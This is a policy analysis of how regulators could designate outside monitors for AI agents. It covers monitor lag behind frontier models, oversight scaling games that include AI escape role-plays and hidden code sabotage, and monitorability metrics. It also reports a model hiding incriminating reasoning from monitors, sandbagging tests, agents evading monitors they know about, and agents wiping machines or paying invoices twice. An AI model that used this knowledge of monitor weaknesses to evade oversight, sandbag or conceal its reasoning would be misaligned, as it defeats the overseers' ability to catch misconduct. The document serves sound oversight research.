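In one version of the proposal, the two companies use a secure server run by a third party instead of handing anything directly to each other. Company A sends the server its critical code. Company B sends its monitor's weights, the numbers that define the model, with instructions to help only with monitoring. Company A then gives the monitor its agents' activity, and the monitor flags anything that looks catastrophic.

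The proponents concede that this would be messy. Company B doesn't want its model to speed up a competitor's research, so it would need proof that company A uses the model only as a monitor. Company A would have to provide that proof without revealing what its agents are doing. A developer whose model is much stronger than its rivals' might also get better monitoring from its own model, despite the shared blind spots. Nobody has yet built a server that both companies would trust with their most valuable property.

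OpenAI and Anthropic have run alignment tests on each other's models, so rivals can cooperate to some extent. But those tests didn't require either company to show the other its daily work.

A protected region of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, could supply part of the proof. Even the machine's owner can't normally read what is inside it, and the hardware signs a statement of exactly which software is running. The two companies could agree on the monitor's instructions beforehand and limit its output to one yes or no per transcript. For 10,000 transcripts, the output would be at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, about as much as a short email.

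Such a tight limit protects company A's secrets but makes the flags less useful. Company B would learn that a transcript was suspicious without learning why. Only company A's staff could open the transcript, and if they dismissed the flag, nobody outside could check whether they were right. The hardware also has known weaknesses, and it can't show that company A submitted every transcript.

### Keeping the records at home

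An operator that won't send its records to an outside monitor can run the monitor in-house. The simplest way is to download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can obtain, and run it on the operator's own machines. A regulator could choose the model and write its instructions. The transcripts would stay with the operator, and no competitor would learn anything from them.

This arrangement gives the operator more control over the monitor. The operator could run the model in private until its agent passed, change the monitor's instructions, or leave out transcripts. A trusted execution environment would reveal changed instructions, but to detect missing transcripts, the outside party needs a session count from someone other than the operator. If the model provider billed for 10,000 agent sessions and the monitor read 9,400, the outside party should ask about the other 600. A commercial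 supplier might also refuse to put its weights on a customer's machines, where the customer could copy them.

Redaction, which means removing sensitive details before a transcript goes to the outside monitor, works well for some kinds of information. A monitor can detect that an agent has copied a password without seeing the password. Software can replace each password with the same label every time it appears, so that the monitor can still follow it from one machine to another. But crude redaction can remove information the monitor needs. If every machine in the opening example became "[MACHINE]", the monitor couldn't detect that the agent had wiped machines 5, 6 and 7 instead of 1, 2 and 3.

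The outside party should therefore test the redaction and the monitor together by running planted cases through both. It also needs a way to check that the operator hasn't redacted evidence of misconduct. An inspector could compare a few original transcripts with the redacted versions on the operator's premises, which would expose far less than sending out all the originals.

A standard log format would mainly reduce the work of integration. Connecting 10 operators to any of 6 monitors could require 60 translations without a standard format, but only 16 if each operator and each supplier wrote one translation to a shared format. Such a format might include the fields in the event records that Hossain and colleagues use: the operation, its exact arguments, the resources involved, the observed effects and where the information came from. Trusted software records these from what the agent does,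 so the monitor doesn't rely on the agent's account.

A common format wouldn't give an outside monitor the context to interpret a company's records, though. If a log correctly reports that an agent wiped a machine called "prod-2", someone would still have to tell the monitor that "prod-2" is an old test machine. A common format would also make it easier to replay past transcripts through many monitors. That would help a regulator compare the monitors on planted cases, but it would equally help an operator find the one that flags least.

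## Whether an outside monitor can keep up with frontier agents

An outside monitor can receive every record it needs and still fail to detect an agent's misconduct. Suppose a regulator approves a monitor in March, and an operator deploys a far more capable agent in November. The monitor may now be older and weaker than the agent, and may miss misconduct that a current model would catch. An operator's own monitor can also fall behind, but the operator can replace it the day a better model comes out, while replacing the outside monitor requires the regulator's approval first.

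### How far behind an approved monitor could be

Three delays add up to put an outside body's monitor behind frontier agents. The outside body may not have access to the best models, because developers keep them private. Developers then release better models while the outside body is approving a monitor. The approved monitor stays the same until the outside body approves a successor, so it falls further behind each month.

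The access gap depends on where the outside body gets its model. If it rents a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, there may be no gap with other released models, although a developer's internal agents may run on unreleased ones. If the operator insists on running the monitor on its own machines, the outside body will probably have to choose an open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. On its index of general capability, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These scores are imprecise. The plausible range for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, is 148 to 159, which overlaps with GPT-5.5's 155 to 166.

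AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months in cyber skills, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The estimate is based on 70 short tasks and simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the network attacks it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, which would include monitoring. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate, from October 2026, of 6 to 7 months for cyber skills.

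A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability if the best models have just improved sharply. Two closed models released in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, accordingly judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the American leaders, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The four-month average may also be too low. *How far behind are open models* argues, from a comparison with private benchmarks, that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

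Suppose the access gap is 4 months and approval takes another 6. Suppose also that the length of task the best agents can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every 4 months. The approved monitor then starts work 10 months behind, and the ratio of task lengths is

2^(10/4) = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7.

If the monitor's model can complete tasks that take a person two hours, the agent can complete tasks that take a person about eleven hours. The table also includes the time since approval.

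| Monitor | Access gap | Approval | Since approval | Total | Ratio of task lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, just approved | 4 months | 6 months | 0 | 10 months | 5.7 |
| Open-weight, a year later | 4 months | 6 months | 12 months | 22 months | 45 |
| Rented closed model, just approved | 0 | 6 months | 0 | 6 months | 2.8 |
| Rented closed model, faster approval, three months later | 0 | 1 month | 3 months | 4 months | 2.0 |

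The approval times are assumptions, and small changes in them matter because the ratio grows exponentially. Still, a regulator that shortened approval and updated the monitor often could reduce the delay more than one that only switched from an open model to a closed one.

These ratios don't measure how much the catch rate falls, so a ratio of 5.7 doesn't mean that it drops from 80% to 14%. Task length measures how much work a model can do, while a monitor only has to recognise that something went wrong. A model that couldn't run a bank's accounts for a week could still notice that an agent had paid the same invoice twice. Many operators also don't use the newest agents. If a bank's invoice agent runs on a year-old model, a monitor 10 months behind the frontier may be more capable than the agent.

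The outside monitor also has to be compared with the one the operator would otherwise use. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, developers often run cheap monitors on most activity and save stronger ones for riskier work, because reading everything with the best model is too expensive. An outside monitor that is 10 months old might be no weaker than the cheap one it replaces. If the approved monitor caught 75% of planted cases in the current agent's transcripts and the operator's alternative caught 80%, the delay would lower the detection rate by five percentage points, regardless of the ratio of task lengths.

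### How much a stronger monitor helps

The most systematic attempt to relate an overseer's ability to its success uses games. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play a "Houdini", which tries to get away with something, against a "Guard", which tries to stop it. They rated each model separately in the two roles on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Houdini's rating is *H* and the Guard's is *G*, the Guard's chance of winning is

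1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers. They propose that skill at a game improves with general ability only within a limited range. Below that range a model can't play properly, and above it further ability makes no difference, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. They found this pattern in a simple counting game. If it also holds for monitoring, an old monitor could catch obvious misconduct as well as a new one but be useless against the most sophisticated kind.

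| Game | The Guard's task | Who improved with general ability | Projected success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the killer among the players | Both, the Guard faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | The Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden sabotage in a program | Both, the Houdini faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | The Guard | 9.4% |

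The percentages are projections for a chain of oversight, not catch rates. In the chain, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still, until the last model is 400 points above the first. The gap is in general ability, so the same 400 points can mean very different odds in different games.

The match results look less alarming for weak monitors. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis barely won half their games against the weakest Guards, which suggests that the 10% figure is an extrapolation beyond the models tested. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their sabotaged programs worked, but they were no better at hiding a working backdoor. In Debate and Wargames, being a stronger model helped Guards but not Houdinis. An outdated monitor could therefore perform worse than a newer one even if new agents were no harder to catch.

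These are simple games played by models from 2025 or earlier. People often found the backdoors obvious, and a model that describes an escape in a role-play may not be able to carry one out. The results are better evidence that the disadvantage of a weak monitor varies with the task than of how large it is.

How a monitor is set up can matter as much as which model it runs on. *No One Monitor Fits All*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tested five models with five monitoring strategies on two types of agent task. GPT-5 did well just by reading the transcript. GPT-4o, an older model, did much better with "blind debate", in which a judge sees the debaters' arguments about the transcript but not the transcript itself. Blind debate raised GPT-4o's AUC (the same measure as the AUROC described earlier) by 0.31. A perfect score is 1, so GPT-4o can't have scored above 0.69 without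 the debate.

No strategy was best for every model. The smaller GPT-4o-mini gained less than stronger models from every strategy, so a better set-up seems to help a mid-range monitor more than a very weak one. A regulator that approves a small, cheap model and hopes to improve it later with better instructions may therefore see little gain.

Extra reasoning can help small monitors, though. When Apollo Research had models score 2,904 trajectories, built by inserting failures into AI coding sessions, more reasoning substantially improved small and mid-sized models such as GPT-5.4 Mini but made almost no difference to the strongest ones. Apollo notes that every model had to write a detailed rationale anyway, which may have given the strongest models all the reasoning they needed. Each model would also need its own threshold, because Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score harshly while Anthropic's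 Sonnet and Opus models were more conservative.

### When a weaker monitor may be enough

The main reason to think that a weaker model can oversee a stronger one is that checking is often easier than doing. An agent might spend hours finding a way around an access restriction, while its monitor only has to notice that it did. *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* reports that a better set-up let weaker monitors oversee stronger agents, although detection got substantially worse when the agents knew about the monitor.

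Checking work is no easier than doing it when the monitor has to redo the work to find the flaw. If an agent quietly picks a statistical method that gives a misleading result, every step in the transcript may look competent. In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, even GPT-6 Astra was far from reliable at spotting sabotaged research projects, and an older monitor would presumably do worse.

A weaker monitor can also make up for some of its weakness by reading the agent's reasoning, where the agent may write down a plan that the monitor would otherwise have to work out. OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, described in the previous section, found that access to the chain of thought helped substantially. But more text can confuse a monitor. *No One Monitor Fits All* found that an agent's reasoning could mislead judges on reward-hacking tasks, and *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability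 to detect sabotage?* found that monitors often did better with less information.

That paper's remedy is to have one monitor pick out the relevant passages and another score only those. With GPT-4.1-mini as the monitor, this raised the detection rate on one coding test by 16.8 percentage points over the next-best method, according to a summary of the work, *How does information access affect LLM monitors*. In other tests it sometimes did only about as well as the alternatives. Models that reason at length are easier to monitor but need better filtering, according to the same summary. An approved monitor might therefore need the agent's full reasoning and a second model to filter it.

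Specialised training is another way to get more from a small model. *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* describes 12 monitors built from GPT-4.1-mini, some with different prompts and some with further training. The researchers tested them on code that passed ordinary tests but failed on specially chosen inputs. The best group of three different monitors improved on a single monitor by 2.4 times as much as three identical ones did. For example, if three identical monitors raised a score from 60 to 65, the three different ones would raise it to 72.

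*Ensemble monitoring for AI control*, a post on the project, reports that every top group of monitors included at least one that was specially trained, both for kinds of attack that were in the training data and for kinds that weren't. The researchers first discarded the worst monitors, then chose from the rest those whose verdicts on attacks had low correlation with one another. An outside body could do this with models it can already obtain. But all 12 monitors came from one small model, and training can't easily teach that model to recognise misconduct it lacks the general ability to understand.

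### Measuring whether a monitor can follow an agent

Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can work out what an agent is doing from its reasoning or other records. OpenAI measures it with a score called g-mean². In its simplest form, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) calculates it, this is

g-mean² = catch rate × (1 − false-positive rate).

The monitor in the hypothetical month from the first section would score 0.80 × 0.96 ≈ 0.77. A monitor that flagged either everything or nothing would score zero.

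The score is convenient for tracking models over time but a poor basis for approving a monitor, because it gives false alarms too little weight when misconduct is rare. A monitor with a 90% catch rate and a 10% false-positive rate scores 0.81. One with an 80% catch rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate scores slightly less, about 0.80. On 10 million mostly harmless transcripts, the higher-scoring monitor would raise about a million false alarms and the other about 10,000.

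*Monitorability as a Free Gift* treats monitorability as a property of the agent alone. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, argue that it depends on both models, because the agent has to include the relevant information and the monitor has to understand it. In their example, an agent does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that also knows this can still follow the working. The same reasoning suggests a problem for old monitors, since a more capable agent may skip steps that only a more capable monitor could fill in.

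A low score can therefore come from a weak monitor or from transcripts that lack the necessary information, and a newer monitor fixes only the first problem. To tell which it is, an outside body could have a much stronger model read the same transcripts. If that model does far better, the approved monitor is too weak. If it does just as badly, the transcripts are probably the problem, and replacing the monitor won't help much.

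In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use a language model to grade whether a person could follow an agent's reasoning and whether that reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored well. Emmons and colleagues say their method complements adversarial tests, in which a model tries to evade the monitor, but can't replace them.

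Agents' reasoning may be becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. The model's system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI based its concerns about evasion largely on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and it judged Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor.

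Some of Astra's reasoning may not appear as text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a design that does part of its reasoning inside the model. OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited how much reasoning happens this way and that the coverage had caused undue alarm. According to the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, AISI could not complete its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent, so there is little outside evidence.

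A fall in monitorability also makes flag counts harder to interpret. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, as OpenAI's other tests suggested, but the monitor could also have caught a smaller share of its misbehaviour.

OpenAI had the same problem with its own current monitors, so it isn't limited to outside ones. Because of this problem, a monitor approved on Sol's transcripts would need to be tested again on Astra's.

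### Approving a named model or a level of performance

A regulator that approves one named model knows which model every operator is running and can compare their results. If the model is open-weight, its developer can't alter or withdraw it, which AISI counts among the benefits of such models. Open models can also be cheap. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model was less capable on that test. An outside body could use some of the savings to run several different monitors on each transcript. But a named model starts to become outdated as soon as the regulator chooses it.

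The regulator could instead set a performance standard and accept any monitor that meets it. For example, it might require a monitor to catch at least 80% of each kind of planted misconduct while flagging no more than 0.1% of harmless transcripts. If testing took two weeks rather than six months, an open-weight monitor in the earlier example would start 4.5 months behind the frontier, and the ratio of task lengths would fall from 5.7 to 2.2. For a rented closed model, the ratio would be about 1.1.

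The approval would have to cover the whole set-up, including the model's instructions, threshold and monitoring strategy. GPT-4o using blind debate is in effect a different monitor from GPT-4o reading a transcript directly. Changing any part would require another test, which would be tolerable if the test were short.

An operator could still submit many monitors until one passed by luck. As calculated earlier, a monitor that truly catches 75% of misconduct has about a 6% chance of catching at least 80% of 200 planted cases. An operator that submitted ten such monitors would have about a 46% chance of getting at least one approved.

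The regulator could retest every monitor that passed, using 200 fresh cases. A monitor that had passed by luck would again have only about a 6% chance of passing. An operator could also choose the most lenient monitor that met the standard without luck. The minimum catch rate would limit the damage, but only for the kinds of misconduct in the test.

Testing a monitor's performance shifts part of the ageing problem from the monitor to the test, because test cases also go out of date. A monitor might catch nearly all the planted cases from agents of two years ago and still miss misconduct by current agents. The regulator would have to keep producing cases with current agents and confirm that each one contained misconduct.

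Guan and colleagues tested whether a monitor could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. They ran each problem 30 times with a prompt to sandbag and 30 times without it, and kept the problems on which the prompt seemed to make the model do worse. Late in one training run, monitorability appeared to drop because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging and the test was counting ordinary mistakes as sandbagging that the monitor had missed.

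They fixed this by using 60% of the runs to decide whether a problem showed a real effect and the other 40% to score the monitor. Late in training, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified, so the new method correctly gave no score. Without a similar check, a regulator could reject a good monitor for failing to find misconduct that never happened.

A fixed pass mark also becomes easier or harder to reach as the cases change. The regulator could add a relative standard, requiring a monitor to catch at least as much as the best open-weight model does on the same cases, at the same false-positive rate. The requirement would rise as open models improved, without anyone having to predict how fast. The open model would be a benchmark, and operators could still use something better.

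An operator shouldn't have to wait for a two-week test to finish before using a clearly better monitor. It could run the new monitor alongside the approved one and send reviewers every transcript that either one flags. This couldn't reduce the number of cases flagged, even if the new monitor later failed the test, but it would add false alarms. If each monitor flagged 0.1% of 10 million harmless transcripts a month, reviewers could get up to 20,000 false alarms a month instead of 10,000, so the operator would need extra reviewers until the test ended.

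## Ways to designate a monitor from outside, and how each can fail

A regulator can take the choice of monitor away from an operator in several ways. It could run a monitor itself, name one model for every operator to use, limit the choice to a list, leave it to a random draw or hand it to a private body. The table defines each arrangement by who chooses the monitor, who pays for it and who receives its flags.

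| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who receives the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator-run monitor | The regulator | Taxpayers, or operators through a levy | The regulator, which informs the operator |
| Single named model | The regulator, once for all operators | Each operator | The operator, which reports totals to the regulator |
| Approved list | The operator, from monitors the regulator has tested | The operator | The operator, which reports totals to the regulator |
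| Random assignment | A draw among qualified suppliers | All operators, through a pool that pays suppliers a set fee | The operator and the body that runs the pool |
| Licensed body | A private organisation with a licence from the regulator | Its members, through fees | The licensed body, which passes serious cases to the regulator |

An approved list is the weakest form of designation, because the operator still makes the final choice.

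In the first section, a bank's agent paid an invoice twice because it reasoned that the user wanted the queue cleared by noon. Suppose the bank now passes on the agent's chain of thought, and every monitor flags payments that score 60 or more.

| Arrangement | Monitor and its score | What happens to the duplicate payment |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator-run monitor | An older government model: 65 | The regulator tells the bank the next morning, and the bank asks the supplier for its money back |
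| Single named model | The model every bank uses: 90 | The bank's fraud team recovers the money the same day |
| Approved list | The most lenient of six approved monitors: 50 | Nobody notices |
| Random assignment | A monitor the bank drew by chance: 50 | Nobody notices at first, but a second monitor rereads a sample of transcripts and may find the payment |
| Licensed body | The body's own monitor: 80 | The body asks the bank for an explanation and tells the regulator only if it happens again |

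The scores are invented, and any of these arrangements could have produced a better or worse monitor. The bank missed the payment under the approved list because it had sought out a lenient monitor, and under random assignment because it was unlucky. Under random assignment, someone else also had a chance to find the mistake by rereading, and a regulator could add the same rereading to any of the other arrangements.

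### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on taking the choice of monitor away from the party being monitored comes from pollution audits. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. Plants hired and paid their own auditors from firms certified by the state's pollution regulator, so the system worked like an approved list. It had sensible safeguards: auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

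The audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it for two years, while the others kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

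- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year, which was enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

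Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but back-checks found that 59% did. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining the new system.

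Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to about 0.11. Duflo and colleagues believe those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% when a plant was over ten times the limit. The operator of an AI agent might likewise ignore a monitor's accurate flags about minor misconduct if it expected a penalty only for the worst misconduct.

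Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and produces $7,300 in benefits. They stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions and leave out some of the cost of cutting pollution.

### What the experiment can't separate

The experiment can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself, because each plant in the new system got the whole package. There were too few plants to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. Without random assignment, auditors would still gain business from a reputation for leniency. If an assigned auditor's fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements, the auditor would have a reason to skip them.

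Weaker evidence, from comparisons that were not randomised, suggests that two of the parts helped: paying auditors for accuracy and checking their work. Reported pollution had been falling until accuracy pay began, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system. A regulator that copied only the random draw would be adopting an untested system.

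Gujarat later made some of the changes permanent. Its regulator issued guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a network of economists that includes the study's authors. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that someone must double-check the auditors' work, and describes the changes as part of what the experiment tested. 3ie, which helped fund the study, says the regulator had approved the changes in 2012, so even a willing regulator took about three years to put them into effect.

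The experiment is unusually relevant to monitors because it compared an approved list with random assignment. But a frozen monitor can't favour one client over another as an auditor can, so random assignment would mainly affect the supplier's later decisions, such as whether to release a milder version. A supplier could also save money by running a cheaper model or processing only part of each transcript, which would be equivalent to an auditor skipping measurements.

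Back-checks should work better for AI monitors than for pollution audits, because a second monitor can read the same transcript as the first, while a plant's emissions can change between visits. But the second monitor can only read what the operator sends, and an operator may send nothing. In Gujarat, about 30% of plants submitted no audit in a typical year, despite the threat of closure, and assigning auditors at random didn't noticeably change that.

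### Paying from a common pool

The pool in Gujarat used money raised for the study, so the experiment didn't test whether plants would have paid into it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a permanent fund to pay organisations that assess AI models. Leading AI companies would each contribute 0.05% of what they invest in general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and the fund would select and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

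Continuous monitoring would need a different formula, because its cost depends on how much the agents do. Suppose a fair price is 2 cents per transcript. An operator with 10,000 transcripts a month would owe $200, and one with 10 million would owe $200,000. If the pool paid every supplier the same flat fee, as in Gujarat, a supplier that drew the larger operator would lose money or monitor less carefully. A rate per transcript avoids this, but if the rate is too low, suppliers will use weaker models.

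Operators might accept a pool more readily if they ran it themselves through a licensed body. Koivula and Tlaie describe a German example. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into the inspection organisations known as TÜV. Because the association also insured the boilers, a careless inspection would presumably have cost its members money. A body that monitored sales agents for deceiving customers would lack this incentive to be careful unless its members also shared the cost of compensating those customers.

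### How assigned credit ratings stalled

The United States nearly adopted assignment for credit ratings, where issuers' fees have biased the agencies' judgement. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed a board under the SEC that would assign a rating agency to each issuer. The Senate passed their amendment by a wide majority (Dyess, 2015, *Credit Rating Agency Review Board*), but after an outcry from the rating industry, Congress removed it from the bill that became the Dodd-Frank financial reform act.

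The final law contained a weaker version, section 939F, which told the SEC to study an assignment system for structured finance products (securities built from bundles of loans such as mortgages). The SEC then had to set up the system unless it found that an alternative would better serve investors and the public, according to the law firm Chapman's summary, *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*.

The SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) was a staff study on which the commissioners expressed no view. According to the law firm Orrick, it considered three options: an assignment system, changes to an existing SEC programme, and other ways of paying for ratings. The staff recommended a roundtable. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) described this recommendation as a call for more research before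 any decision.

The roundtable took place in May 2013. According to the SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable* page, one panel discussed assignment, and another discussed the existing programme, which encourages agencies to rate securities without being hired. A third discussed other alternatives to having issuers choose and pay. In April 2015, nearly five years after Congress passed the law, Dyess still wrote about the board as hypothetical.

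An industry spokesperson objected that the plan would replace the agencies' independent judgement with a "government-endorsed ratings assignment board". CEPR (2013), an American think tank, replied that the government already decides which agencies' ratings count. That seems right, though incomplete. Assigning an agency to a bond doesn't determine the rating, just as assigning a monitor to a bank doesn't determine the monitor's verdict on a transcript.

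Dyess concludes that the board would add bureaucracy and create new conflicts of interest but was still the best available way to break the link between issuer and agency. Section 939F let the SEC keep looking for a better alternative, and the SEC did so. A law on AI monitors could avoid the same delay by setting a date on which random assignment begins if the regulator hasn't adopted another system.

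Monitoring could also be set up like the programme for unsolicited ratings. A rule could require an operator to open its transcripts to any qualified supplier, which could then publish what the operator's own monitor had missed. These suppliers would not depend on the operator for business, but someone would have to pay them to read the transcripts, and more companies would hold the operator's secrets.

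### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires monitoring in some cases but lets the company choose the monitor. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), organisations that use high-risk systems must follow the developer's instructions, provide competent human oversight, check the quality of input data, monitor the system and keep logs, and suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk. A bank could formally meet these duties with a monitor it had picked for its leniency.

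Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that whether an agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on its use. High-risk uses fall in areas such as education and the administration of justice, so an agent that pays supplier invoices probably wouldn't qualify. The EU has also delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's reliance on self-regulation and occasional oversight is poorly suited to agents.

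American proposals have tended to favor audits and certification. California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models and applications. These bodies would have resembled the licensed body in the table, except that they would have certified a product rather than read its transcripts every day. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Some developers have also agreed to embed outside evaluators, but the developers still run the monitors.

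A British proposal comes closer to a regulator-run monitor. The Mills Review, published in 2026 by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, examined how AI may change retail finance. According to Reed and colleagues, it recommended that the FCA develop its own AI-enabled system that uses agents to supervise firms. The system would look at individual firms and at the risks from many firms sharing the same models, cloud services and data.

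Such a system could find patterns that no single bank's monitor can. If 30 banks' agents each made one odd payment to the same supplier, each bank would see a minor mistake, while the FCA could see a likely fraud. The FCA could do this using the flags and logs of the banks' own monitors, without choosing those monitors, but it would then miss whatever they had missed.

### One blind spot at every operator

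A single named model gives every operator the same blind spots. Suppose 50 banks run payment agents, and a new way of disguising duplicate payments has a 20% chance of getting past any given monitor. If the monitors' errors are independent and the banks are split evenly among them, the risk looks like this:

| Different monitors in use | Banks exposed, on average | Chance that at least one bank is exposed | Chance that all 50 are exposed |
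|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 10 | 36% | 4% |
| 5 | 10 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 10 | 89% | 0.00001% |

On average, 10 banks are exposed however many monitors are in use, but with only one monitor the trick works at all 50 banks or at none. If a loss at one bank is manageable but simultaneous losses at all 50 could disrupt payments across the country, the regulator should prefer several monitors. Several monitors also make discovery more likely, because a bank whose monitor catches the trick can warn the others.

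Real monitors share some blind spots, which limits this benefit. If 10% of new tricks fooled every model on the market, a new trick would still have about a 10% chance of exposing all 50 banks, even if each bank used a different monitor. The regulator would have to cover those cases another way, such as with human review or ordinary software that checks whether someone has already paid an invoice.

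Reed and colleagues warn of similar problems when firms use agents built on similar models. The agents may converge on the same strategy without anyone coordinating them, and the failure of one large provider could disrupt many firms at once. Reed and colleagues also foresee AI systems that monitor online content coming to make the same mistakes about what to allow. All of this could happen without designation, since operators may all buy from the cheapest or best-known vendor anyway.

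A single model lets the regulator fix a newly discovered weakness for everyone at once. The regulator could keep most of this advantage by naming one model and having a different one reread a sample of transcripts. With random assignment or an approved list, it could cap the share of banks that any one monitor covers. If the cap were a third, a faulty update to one monitor would affect at most a third of banks.

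If one supplier becomes indispensable anyway, financial law offers a partial remedy. The British Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The supplier must then carry out self-assessments and scenario tests, and the regulator reviews it every year. These checks test whether the service keeps running, so a monitor could pass them all and still miss the same fraud at every firm that uses it.

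### Capture and lobbying

A regulator can come to serve the companies it supervises, which economists call regulatory capture. A regulator that chooses AI monitors would be vulnerable to this because it needs expertise that few people outside the industry have. Reed and colleagues suggest that only the staff of major AI providers may have the expertise to analyse risks across the AI supply chain, and that the law might have to make those providers do the analysis. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that industry involvement in setting standards could weaken the rules. If the providers also sold monitors, they could define the test that their own products had to pass.

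Suppliers would also lobby hard for designation because it guarantees customers, even if banks think little of the monitor. Dyess describes how good credit ratings had similar value to bond issuers because regulations obliged large investors to buy highly rated bonds. Issuers began to design their products around the rating agencies' models. Established monitor suppliers would also want entry requirements that newcomers couldn't meet. Dyess notes that three credit rating agencies already rate about 95% of issues.

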